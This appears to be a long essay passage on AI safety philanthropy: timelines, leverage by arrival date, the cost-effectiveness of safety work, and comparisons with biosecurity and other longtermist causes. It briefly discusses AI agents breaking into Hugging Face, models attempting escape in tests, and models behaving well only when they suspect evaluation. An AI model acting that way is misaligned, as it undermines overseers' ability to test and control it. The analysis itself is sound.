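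More work on AI risk is unlikely to have almost no value both if AI arrives soon and if it arrives late, because the obstacles in one case are weaker in the other. If AI arrives soon, little time remains, but researchers can already study systems much like the dangerous ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that research on current methods is more likely to be relevant in this case. If AI arrives late, particular results may go out of date, but trained people and working institutions remain useful.

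Some projects can also finish quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. By September, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, had helped with an independent investigation of the break-in. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for it. But approving a grant is much easier than solving a problem, and a new institute may need years to produce its best work.

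Research can also hedge against the late case. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an independent research fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, it argued for work that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The dilemma is strongest against ten-year projects that apply only to 2026 models, which few people propose.

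### What would count as progress?

Singh reports that researchers still have no way to guarantee that an advanced AI system will behave as intended in unfamiliar situations. They can make progress without such a guarantee, but outsiders will find that progress hard to judge. Suppose a company cancels a release, at a commercial cost, because the model does badly in alignment tests. The tests have found a fault, but removing it is harder than finding it. If the company releases a successor a few weeks later, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the problem the company has fixed.

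A large fall in bad behaviour from one model to the next would look more like a repair. Suppose a company tests its models in a closed environment, and one model tries to escape in 40% of the tests but its successor in only 4%. That would be a 90% fall in a behaviour that matters directly to the risk of losing control of AI.

Even then, the successor might not be safer. As Singh notes, testing can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious ones remain. A model may also behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

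This problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose the successor suspects a test 95% of the time and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 4% of all tests, it misbehaves in 80% of the tests it doesn't suspect. A model could also suspect a test without acting any differently, but until researchers can rule out that it behaves better when it suspects one, a low rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence of safety.

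A fall like this would therefore support only the claim that developers can greatly reduce a specific bad behaviour they know how to test for. They might not be able to do the same for a model that is trying to pass the test, which is the case that matters most for an AI takeover. That case is also a fairly well-defined research problem, so the donor could fund work on it.

### How much risk does the work remove?

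Nobody has measured how much safety work reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews the possible methods and rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely, which leaves direct estimates based on judgement.

The Pennsylvania undergraduate assumed that each doubling of total effort cuts the risk by 5%, after a commenter on the EA Forum suggested 5–10%. The student put the field's total effort at roughly 15,000 researcher-years. If the risk starts at 10%, the donor's $100,000, which buys half a year of one person's work, cuts it by about one in 4 million. Such calculations are fragile. The student mistakenly attributed a 0.75% estimate of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose actual figure was 25%, and now endorses the essay only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

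*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, gives a middle and a low estimate. The middle estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five percentage points, which means half a year of one person's work lowers the probability by one in a million on average. The low estimate assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point, which lowers the average for the same half-year to one in 4 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 4,000, and no existing evidence rules out either.

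Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what a country should spend if it counts only people already alive. Jones supposes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which money could remove, and values each American life at about $10 million. Some spending is worthwhile if

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. Jones sets these at 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so their product is 3, and the best plan is to spend almost 16% of GDP every year. If money is only a fifth as effective, the product drops to 0.6 and the best plan is to spend nothing.

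Jones doesn't know how effective the spending would be, so he also runs ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of the runs. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the modelling suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is about 0.6% of that sum.

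This is a strong argument for spending more if safety work has even moderate effects, but it can't show that safety work has those effects. The same is true of Gan's model. In that model, moving computing power early from customers to safety research comes within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slows research on more capable AI. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks a slowdown is politically impossible, but it depends on an assumed link between safety research and risk.

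A sceptic who says the work achieves nothing is also guessing. Someone who gives the one-in-a-million estimate only a 10% chance of being right, and expects no effect otherwise, should still expect an effect of one in 10 million, the same as the donor's equal share of a one-point reduction. The favourable estimates account for most of the average, so the donor can ignore them only if she is almost certain they are wrong.

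### When the work might do harm

That average leaves out the possibility that safety work increases the risk. A commenter on the undergraduate's essay calls this its biggest omission, and believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Another commenter thinks even useless work does harm by drawing attention away from better work.

A small side effect can cancel a small benefit. Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A donation that directly cuts the risk by one in 10 million then does more harm than good if it also brings dangerous AI forward by more than about five minutes. If it instead delays dangerous AI by five minutes, it does about twice as much good, and nobody can predict effects that small.

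In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. Helping a stranger across the road may lead to a future dictator's birth, but it could just as easily prevent it. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that people can ignore such effects because there is no more reason to expect one than the other. Complex cluelessness, which is harder to dismiss, arises when there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. AI safety is an example, since research that makes models obey people may prevent an AI takeover but also make the models more profitable.

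We can represent complex cluelessness with a range of probabilities. Suppose a donor's evidence is compatible with any chance from 40% to 70% that her gift helps, and that the gift does equal harm if it doesn't help. Its expected effect then ranges from −20% to +40% of the good it would do if it helped. She can't say that giving is better than not giving, and making the gift slightly more effective doesn't change that.

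If complex cluelessness defeats the case for AI safety work, it also threatens the case for most alternatives. Bednets change population size, which could have good or bad effects over centuries. Keeping the money isn't neutral either, because an ordinary stock market fund invests in AI companies. In a 2020 talk, Greaves was sympathetic to one possible response, looking for actions with more predictable long-run effects. Complex cluelessness is therefore a good reason to be selective about AI safety work, but not to prefer bednets or savings to all of it.

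Doubt about whether a gift will do good or harm can also be a reason to wait. If a gift has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, giving now is worth 0.2 units on average. A donor who waits until she knows which it is, and gives only if it is good, can expect 0.6 units if she is not too late. Waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds two thirds. But this assumes that she will find out, and researchers still disagree about whether work from years ago did net harm. When a gift's effect is this uncertain, she would often do better to fund a different project now.

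Some projects have fewer ways to backfire. An outside team that checks a company's safety claims does little to make the company's models more capable. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to customers, so it needs a stronger justification. The undergraduate's critic advises people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain how past work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. It is reasonable to expect this of a funder, though it is a lot to ask of a student.

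### Urgency as a reason to race

If powerful AI is coming soon whatever anyone does, a company or country can use warnings about AI as a reason to develop it faster, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise build it first.

Every competitor can accept the argument, and all of them can end up worse off by their own standards as a result. Suppose each of two companies believes that its own AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's 20%, and that racing multiplies the winner's risk by 1.3. They are equally likely to finish first unless only one races, in which case that company is sure to win. Each company then puts the risk at 15% if neither races, 13% if it races alone, 26% if only its rival races, and 19.5% if both race. Racing therefore looks better to each company whatever the other does, but both believe the risk is higher when both race than when neither does.

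The remedy is an agreement that both sides can check, and warnings about AI have produced some support for one. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to slow down, accept outside evaluators and coordinate internationally. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported him. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI still launched new products on the same day, and Google followed a day later. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

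New products are a crude measure of restraint, since companies could slow their most dangerous research while still selling chatbots. But so far the public has seen more agreement that the risk is urgent than restraint in response. A donor who wants to avoid speeding up the race can fund the evaluators and verification methods that an agreement to slow down would need. She should be wary of a company that cites short timelines mainly to attract funding.

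### When the dates pass

Urgent warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who make them. Singh quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027. If life looks much the same in 2029, many people will conclude that the whole concern was a mistake, and they may then ignore a later, correct warning, as Hanson feared.

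Forecasters can fairly reply that most of them give probabilities. Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, so he thinks it probably won't happen. If someone finds his figure and a sceptic's 2% equally credible, and the year passes with neither superintelligence nor a slowdown, their confidence in Christiano's view should fall from 50% to about 40%. That is a modest change, but the public rarely reads warnings this carefully, and campaigners who leave out the probability make it harder to do so.

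Staying silent until the date is certain would be worse, because institutions need years to prepare. Campaigners can protect their credibility by relying less on dates and more on things people can check, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. They can also ask governments to prepare rules that take effect when AI reaches a set level of capability, which would make sense whether that happened in 2027 or 2040. Coefficient Giving takes a similar approach with its grants. It is acting faster because AI may arrive within a few years, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

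## Which arrival dates should the work aim at?

A donor who has decided to give soon still has to choose what to fund. Suppose one group wants $100,000 to write detailed safety plans that an AI company could carry out in 2027 with existing techniques. Another wants the same sum to train AI safety researchers in China, where building up a field may take ten years. Both would spend the money straight away, but the plans will help most if powerful AI arrives early, while the training will help most if it arrives late.

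The less likely date may be the better one to back if her money can do much more good in that scenario.

### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario occurs, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. Work aimed at a scenario has an expected value of

probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario

Suppose the donor gives a 30% chance that AI arrives early, and thinks her money would then do three times as much good as if AI arrived late. Early work has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for late work, so she should aim at the early scenario even though it is less likely. The two would be equal if her money did 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 times, as much good in the early scenario as in the late one.

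An early attempt to put numbers on this is Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. "Soon" meant human-level AI within 20 years, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. He assumed that an extra unit of work adds less to the chance of success the more work a problem will receive in total before its deadline. The value of work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is then

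(early probability ÷ late probability) × (early relevance ÷ late relevance) × (late resources ÷ early resources)

Relevance is how well people can tell today what will turn out to be useful. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late problem would eventually get 10 times as much work. Multiplying these ratios implies that extra work on early arrival would do about 3.3 times as much good in expectation, mainly because of the last ratio.

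Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work. If a donor raises the total effort on a problem by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher until the deadline, however far off it is. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, not on the resources still to come. The researchers' median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much, which makes early work 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as late work. Late work is therefore about 1.5 times as valuable as early work in this model.

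He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The researchers' guesses for the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4 in place of 10, the first model gives 0.46, which favours late work. The argument from neglect therefore depends on how fast the field will grow, and the researchers disagreed about that by a factor of about 20.

### The case for aiming early

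In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, argued that most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines, partly because he finds early arrival fairly likely. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice his previous figure. At 30%, work aimed at early arrival is the better choice if it has more than 2.3 times the leverage of work aimed at later arrival, and he gives several reasons to expect high leverage.

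Early scenarios are more neglected. Trevor Levin, condensing Greenblatt's arguments in Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, points out that a later arrival gives world leaders time to take up the problem and existing projects time to pay off. Early scenarios are also easier to target. If AI arrives by 2028, people already have a good idea of which companies will build it, which methods they will use and which politicians will be in office. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think better about problems that feel close and concrete.

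He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most work achieves more where the danger is greater. That depends on how great the danger is. In the S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer use, extra preparedness helps in proportion to Q × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance that AGI goes well. Suppose again that early arrival has a 30% chance. An optimist might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI arrives early and 4% if it arrives late. Extra preparedness is then worth

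early: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048

late: 0.7 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.027

so the optimist should aim early. A pessimist who puts the risk at 99% and 70% gets 0.003 for early work and 0.147 for late work, and should aim late by a factor of about 50. The policy researcher Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes both attitudes. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should fight the fire where it is most likely to break out, while people who think it is very likely should put their effort into the scenarios where humanity still has a chance.

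Greenblatt's last argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This could be enough to favor aiming at early arrival even if leverage is the same in both scenarios. For example, if there is a 30% chance of early arrival and work aimed at late arrival would be useless in that case, work aimed at early arrival is still the better choice if it keeps more than 57% of its value when AI comes late.

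Delaney makes the related point that someone who prepares for 2028 can make a new plan if AI hasn't arrived by 2029, but someone who prepares for 2040 has no time to do so if AI arrives in 2028. The exception is work that can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community.

The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the work should go into making the future better, not just into preventing catastrophe, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He disagrees with both claims but is very unsure.

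### What the future would be worth

Mia Taylor and MacAskill had developed that objection in January, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But they argue that people who compare dates usually consider only how much they can reduce the risk, and overlook how good the future would be if they succeeded.

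They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is almost certainly the first to do it. Progress is very fast because it comes mainly from better software, and most governments have barely begun to use AI. In the 2035 scenario, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread through society, and China may be in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead, and safety researchers have had almost 20 more years to understand the problem.

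Work can reduce the chance of takeover, or it can improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, combines the two in a formula. Write P for the chance of avoiding takeover and K for the value of the future if people do avoid it. K runs from 0, which is the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the best future that anyone could achieve. If some piece of work raises these to P′ and K′, the gain is

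(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The first term is the gain from reducing takeover risk, and it is small if K is small. For example, stopping an AI takeover achieves much less if a dictator then takes control of everything. The second term is the gain from improving the future, and it is small if takeover is likely, because the improvement then probably never happens.

There are reasons to expect K to be higher if AI arrives late. AI research can speed itself up through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the quickest to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early explosion is likely to be faster than a late one. A slower explosion gives institutions more warning and lets them use AI systems they still control to work out a response. With a late arrival, the world would also have had an extra eight to eighteen years to learn.

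But other considerations favour early arrival. China is more likely to lead if AI comes late, and Taylor and MacAskill think that authoritarian control makes a very good future less likely. A late arrival also means more years in which AI can help someone design a pandemic but can't yet protect everyone from one.

To weigh these against each other, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance that four things go right, given no AI takeover. Each percentage is conditional on everything in the rows above it going right too.

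| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
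| Value of the future (product of the rows above) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

"Good enough" values are those that would lead people to roughly the right values if they thought long and carefully. The final row is a plain multiplication. The Forethought note has the same totals except for 2045, where it has 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill.

To get the figures in the top row, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country in the 2027 scenario, and the United States an 85% chance. She thinks a tiny group would then take control in about 50% of the Chinese cases and 22% of the American ones. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that no tiny group takes control. For 2035 she raises China's chance of a decisive advantage to 30% and lowers America's to 55%, but she also lowers the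 risk of an American coup to 10%, because a slower intelligence explosion gives people more time to prevent one. The total risk falls to about 20%.

On Taylor's estimates, a future without takeover is 29% more valuable if the automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027 (0.27/0.21 ≈ 1.29). On MacAskill's, it is 54% more valuable. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If she thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, those thresholds rise to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

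Taylor's totals for the value of the future are about four times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because she is far more hopeful about the values of those in power. Both still rate 2035 as the best date, but their agreement offers limited reassurance because nearly all of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from two uncertain rows, values and reflection. If those rows had the same figures for both dates, the 2035 future would be only 4% more valuable than the 2027 one on Taylor's estimates and 6% more valuable on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection.

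They call the piece a rough research note and list many simplifying assumptions that they think are too strong. They began by expecting the future to be better the later AI arrives, because early scenarios seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing influence mattered. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. Their main point is that K belongs in the calculation at all.

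Even taken at face value, Taylor and MacAskill's 54% is a modest correction. The researchers in Cotton-Barratt's survey expected the late problem to get ten times as much work as the early one. If that is even roughly right, the early problem's neglect outweighs the correction several times over.

They reply that the people who care about the problem will also have more to give later. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and growth at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six between 2027 and 2035. But, as Carol N argues about AI shares, growing savings don't help a donor much if other people's giving grows just as fast, and philanthropic funding for AI safety more than tripled in 2026.

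### Different dates for different people

Taylor and MacAskill recommend different dates for different people. They say that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start immediately should concentrate on the early end of a range from two to ten years. If AI automates its own research by 2027, the work will be short of skilled people rather than money, so each of those people will matter a lot.

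They advise funders to aim closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because there is no time to start large projects or train new staff. A later and slower explosion would give funders time to build up, and perhaps a period when they could hire AI workers to do the research.

This advice suits a large foundation better than a donor with $100,000, who doesn't need a project that can absorb a billion dollars. She can pay for half a year of work by a researcher who already has the skills but lacks a salary. That puts her in much the same position as the people Taylor and MacAskill tell to aim early. But by December 2026 the end of 2027 is only a year away, so a project aimed at that date has to be nearly ready to start.

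They argue that people who want to improve futures in which AI does not take over should aim at arrival ten or more years away, such as the 2045 scenario. They think takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing it and because a slower intelligence explosion would let developers use weaker AI systems they trust to check stronger ones. The best argument against this is that current AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing before they learn anything else, which gives them a good grasp of human values. A later kind of AI that learned only by winning strategy games might be much harder to align.

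This is the weakest of the three recommendations. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% when AI arrives early and 90% when it arrives late, the same improvement to the future is worth 29% more in the late scenario. That advantage disappears if people can improve the future 22% less in 2045 than they can now, and Taylor and MacAskill say they can't tell whether people will be able to do more or less. Researchers may understand the problems much better by then. They have seriously studied AI-enabled coups, for instance, only in the last few years. But many people in the safety field now work at or alongside the leading AI companies, and they would probably lose that access if a government took over the projects or if China took the lead.

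Delaney weighs most of the same considerations and tentatively suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. That is about 2028 on Kokotajlo's March distribution and around 2033 on Ord's. He also thinks people should specialise by what they are able to do, even if they agree completely about the forecasts. The table combines his examples with Taylor and MacAskill's.

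| Work | When it has most leverage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy inside AI companies | Very early arrival | Staff can change what a company does within months |
| Plans that use existing techniques | Early arrival | The techniques may soon be out of date |
| US government policy | Almost any date | Washington matters in nearly every scenario |
| Backing candidates for state office | 2035 or later | They need years to reach more powerful positions |
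| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 or later | The students have to finish their training |
| AI safety research in China | Later arrival | The field takes time to build, and China is more likely to matter |

### When people make the decisions

All of these comparisons use the date of some technical milestone. Levin argues in his Coefficient Giving post that people should care more about when the most important decisions get made. People have probably made some of these decisions already and will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to overpower humanity. If humanity survives that, it will face further choices about what to use AI for. The most important decisions are therefore spread over many years.

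He divides the future into four periods that roughly match American presidential terms, and takes from Greenblatt a rough estimate of how much of the total importance falls in each. To allow for leverage, he then multiplies the years before 2029 by 3 and the years after 2036 by 1/3, and leaves the rest alone:

15 × 3 = 45

25 × 1 = 25

20 × 1 = 20

40 × 1/3 = 13.3

These add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total turns them back into percentages. The next table shows his result and the results with weaker multipliers.

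| Period | Equal multipliers (importance alone) | Multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 | Levin's 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 32% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 21% | 13% |

With equal multipliers, the years after 2036 are the most important and the years before 2029 the least. Levin's multipliers reverse that order completely.

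He applies this to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. Suppose the degree makes her 40% more effective each year afterwards, until 2036, when it stops mattering. If she considers only a median date for transformative AI at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or for five years at 1.4 times the effect, and the two options have the same total effect.

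If she uses decision importance instead, working without the degree is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and getting the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so she should study. But with Levin's multipliers, going straight to work is worth 87 and the degree only 61, because she would spend the two years that matter most in a classroom. Going straight to work is better whenever the multiplier for those years is above 1.2, so it doesn't have to be close to 3.

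The choice is harder for a student who wants a five-year doctorate from 2027 to 2031. If its benefits last for the rest of his career and he does nothing useful for AI safety while he studies, the doctorate has to make him 2.6 times as effective to be worth the time on Levin's weights, or 1.5 times with equal multipliers. A student who does good safety research during the doctorate needs a smaller improvement in either case.

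Levin took the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He calls this crude and says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong", though he thinks the arguments for a larger gap are about as good as those for a smaller one. The estimates of decision importance are also rough figures, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation.

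There are two reasons to think the multiplier of 3 is now somewhat too high. First, Coefficient Giving alone expects to give about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in the year of the survey, so the near future is less neglected than it was. Second, Levin justifies his multipliers by neglect and tractability, without considering how good the future would be. If the multipliers leave that out, we can adjust for it using MacAskill's estimates. Dividing 3 by 1.54, and 1/3 by about 1.6, lowers the share of the years before 2029 from 44% to 35%. Those years are still the most important period, but only slightly ahead of 2029–2032, which has 30%.

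Levin doesn't conclude that everyone should abandon long-term plans. He isn't sure the field's current division of effort is far from what his weights imply. He considers a master's degree a fairly safe bet, because it is still useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029. Research aimed at a distant arrival is riskier, since the researcher has to guess what AI will look like by then.

### Projects that take five years or more

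In his March essay for Forethought, Ord warns against the opposite mistake of choosing one date, and argues that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later than that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

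Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't justify picking the most convenient date. Ord compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor has to prepare even though the experts agree that it may well not erupt. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world.

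He therefore wants people to hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far, and are now betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it.

If AI arrives in 2035, the world will be very different by then. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years before Ord wrote. By 2035, a crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, American export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry, and unemployment may have made AI the main issue in politics. Ord concludes that people should be less keen on plans that depend on the details of the present, and less willing to compromise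 their values to please whoever currently runs the AI companies. He also advises them to spend less time on daily AI news.

Above all, Ord defends projects that take a long time to produce results. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but he has since met many people who work on existential risks because they read it.

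For a while Ord thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and reach enough readers to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so even if the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of its expected value. Writing it is still the best use of his time if, ignoring that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best alternative with an immediate effect. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should stick with it about half the time.

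The argument depends on his forecast. A reader who gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years should expect a book to keep only 40% of its value, so the book would have to be 2.5 times as good as the alternative. Several forecasters have moved to dates that early since March. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a reason to keep some slow projects going even on short timelines. By about 2030 the AI industry will be buying so much of the world's supply of chips that it can't keep expanding its computing power at the present rate. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may take much longer.

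Ord also concedes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He accepts that in some cases this counts against slow projects more than the risk of finishing too late does. Suppose a book would do 10 units of good if it came out in time, and five years of direct work would do 4. On Ord's odds the book is worth 8, twice as much as the direct work. But if present neglect doubles the value of direct work, the two are equal, and with Levin's multiplier of 3 the direct work is worth 12.

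## How should urgent AI work be weighed against other work for the long-run future?

Every project the donor has compared so far concerns AI. Her $100,000 could also buy respirators for the next pandemic, or pay for research on what a good future would look like. Because she can spend each dollar only once, she has to weigh these projects against AI safety even if she is sure that AI is dangerous and arriving soon.

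### The main alternatives

Preventing engineered pandemics is the closest rival to AI work. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in ten from misaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* explains that most of the biological danger comes from engineered diseases, because evolution favours natural diseases that survive and spread well, not those that kill the most people. Another worry is mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them.

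The best argument for biosecurity work is that people already know what to build. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists the four parts of its biosecurity team's plan: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that stop germs spreading, detection systems that work on unknown diseases, and fast development of medical countermeasures. Donors can check some of this work directly, for example by counting stockpiled respirators, while nobody can yet check whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence.

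A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the case for preventing one rests partly on its indirect effects. Forethought argues that a catastrophe that killed billions could leave the world less democratic, open-minded and cooperative, and so less likely to achieve a great future. Governments preparing for war would also find it harder to agree to slow AI development.

Better values and institutions could help against every risk, including those nobody has thought of yet. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) suggest that better education would produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that better forecasting would reveal dangers earlier. They are more confident that such work would lower existential risk than they are about how much it would do so.

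Research on priorities can do good by redirecting other people's money. Suppose a $1 million study persuades funders to move 1% of $2 billion a year to projects that do twice as much good per dollar. In one year, that would do as much good as another $20 million of ordinary giving, though the study would achieve nothing if nobody acted on it. Research that compares causes may also be neglected. *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of prioritization research now compares projects within one cause.

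Movement building similarly increases the number of people working on a problem. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But the funder chose this example after it had succeeded, and some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway.

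A list this long may make some of these projects look more valuable than they are. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard argument for longtermism supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the view that a few key decision-makers should put far more resources into a handful of technological risks. Expansive longtermism adds that people could greatly improve the far future in many very different ways, and that effects on the far future matter most in nearly all decisions. It also holds that this would stay true even if people already devoted more than half of the world's income to the far future.

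Greaves and Tarsney don't settle whether minimal or expansive longtermism is right, but they consider the arguments for the expansive version much more speculative. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has lasting effects. Most other plans for improving the far future depend on a long chain of causes that nobody can predict well. If minimal longtermism is true, calling a hopeless project "longtermist" may give it the credibility of AI safety or biosecurity.

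The two versions also differ on how soon the good opportunities run out. Minimal longtermism might call for spending less than 2% of world GDP, but 2% is more than $2 trillion a year, over a thousand times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The donor therefore needn't worry that the world is close to spending enough on the long-run future, and only has to consider which opportunities are real.

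### Survival times quality

A broader version of the model that Taylor and MacAskill applied to AI takeover helps to compare work that prevents catastrophe with work that improves what comes afterwards. Let P now stand for the chance that humanity survives this century, and let Q, like their K, be the quality of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best possible. The expected value of the future is then

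P × Q

Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe (P) is 0.9 and the quality of the future if we avoid it (Q) is 0.2, which makes the value 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Raising Q by one point adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 4.5 times as much. The donor should therefore fund work on quality if a point of Q costs less than 4.5 times as much as a point of P. Removing the 10% risk of catastrophe would raise the value to 0.20, and so would raising Q from 0.2 to about 0.22.

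In August 2025 Forethought released *Better Futures*, a series of essays that uses this model. MacAskill led the series and wrote two of the essays with Moorhouse. The series' main claim is that humanity is much closer to the highest possible P than to the highest possible Q. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates this with a survival chance of 80% and a quality of 10%.

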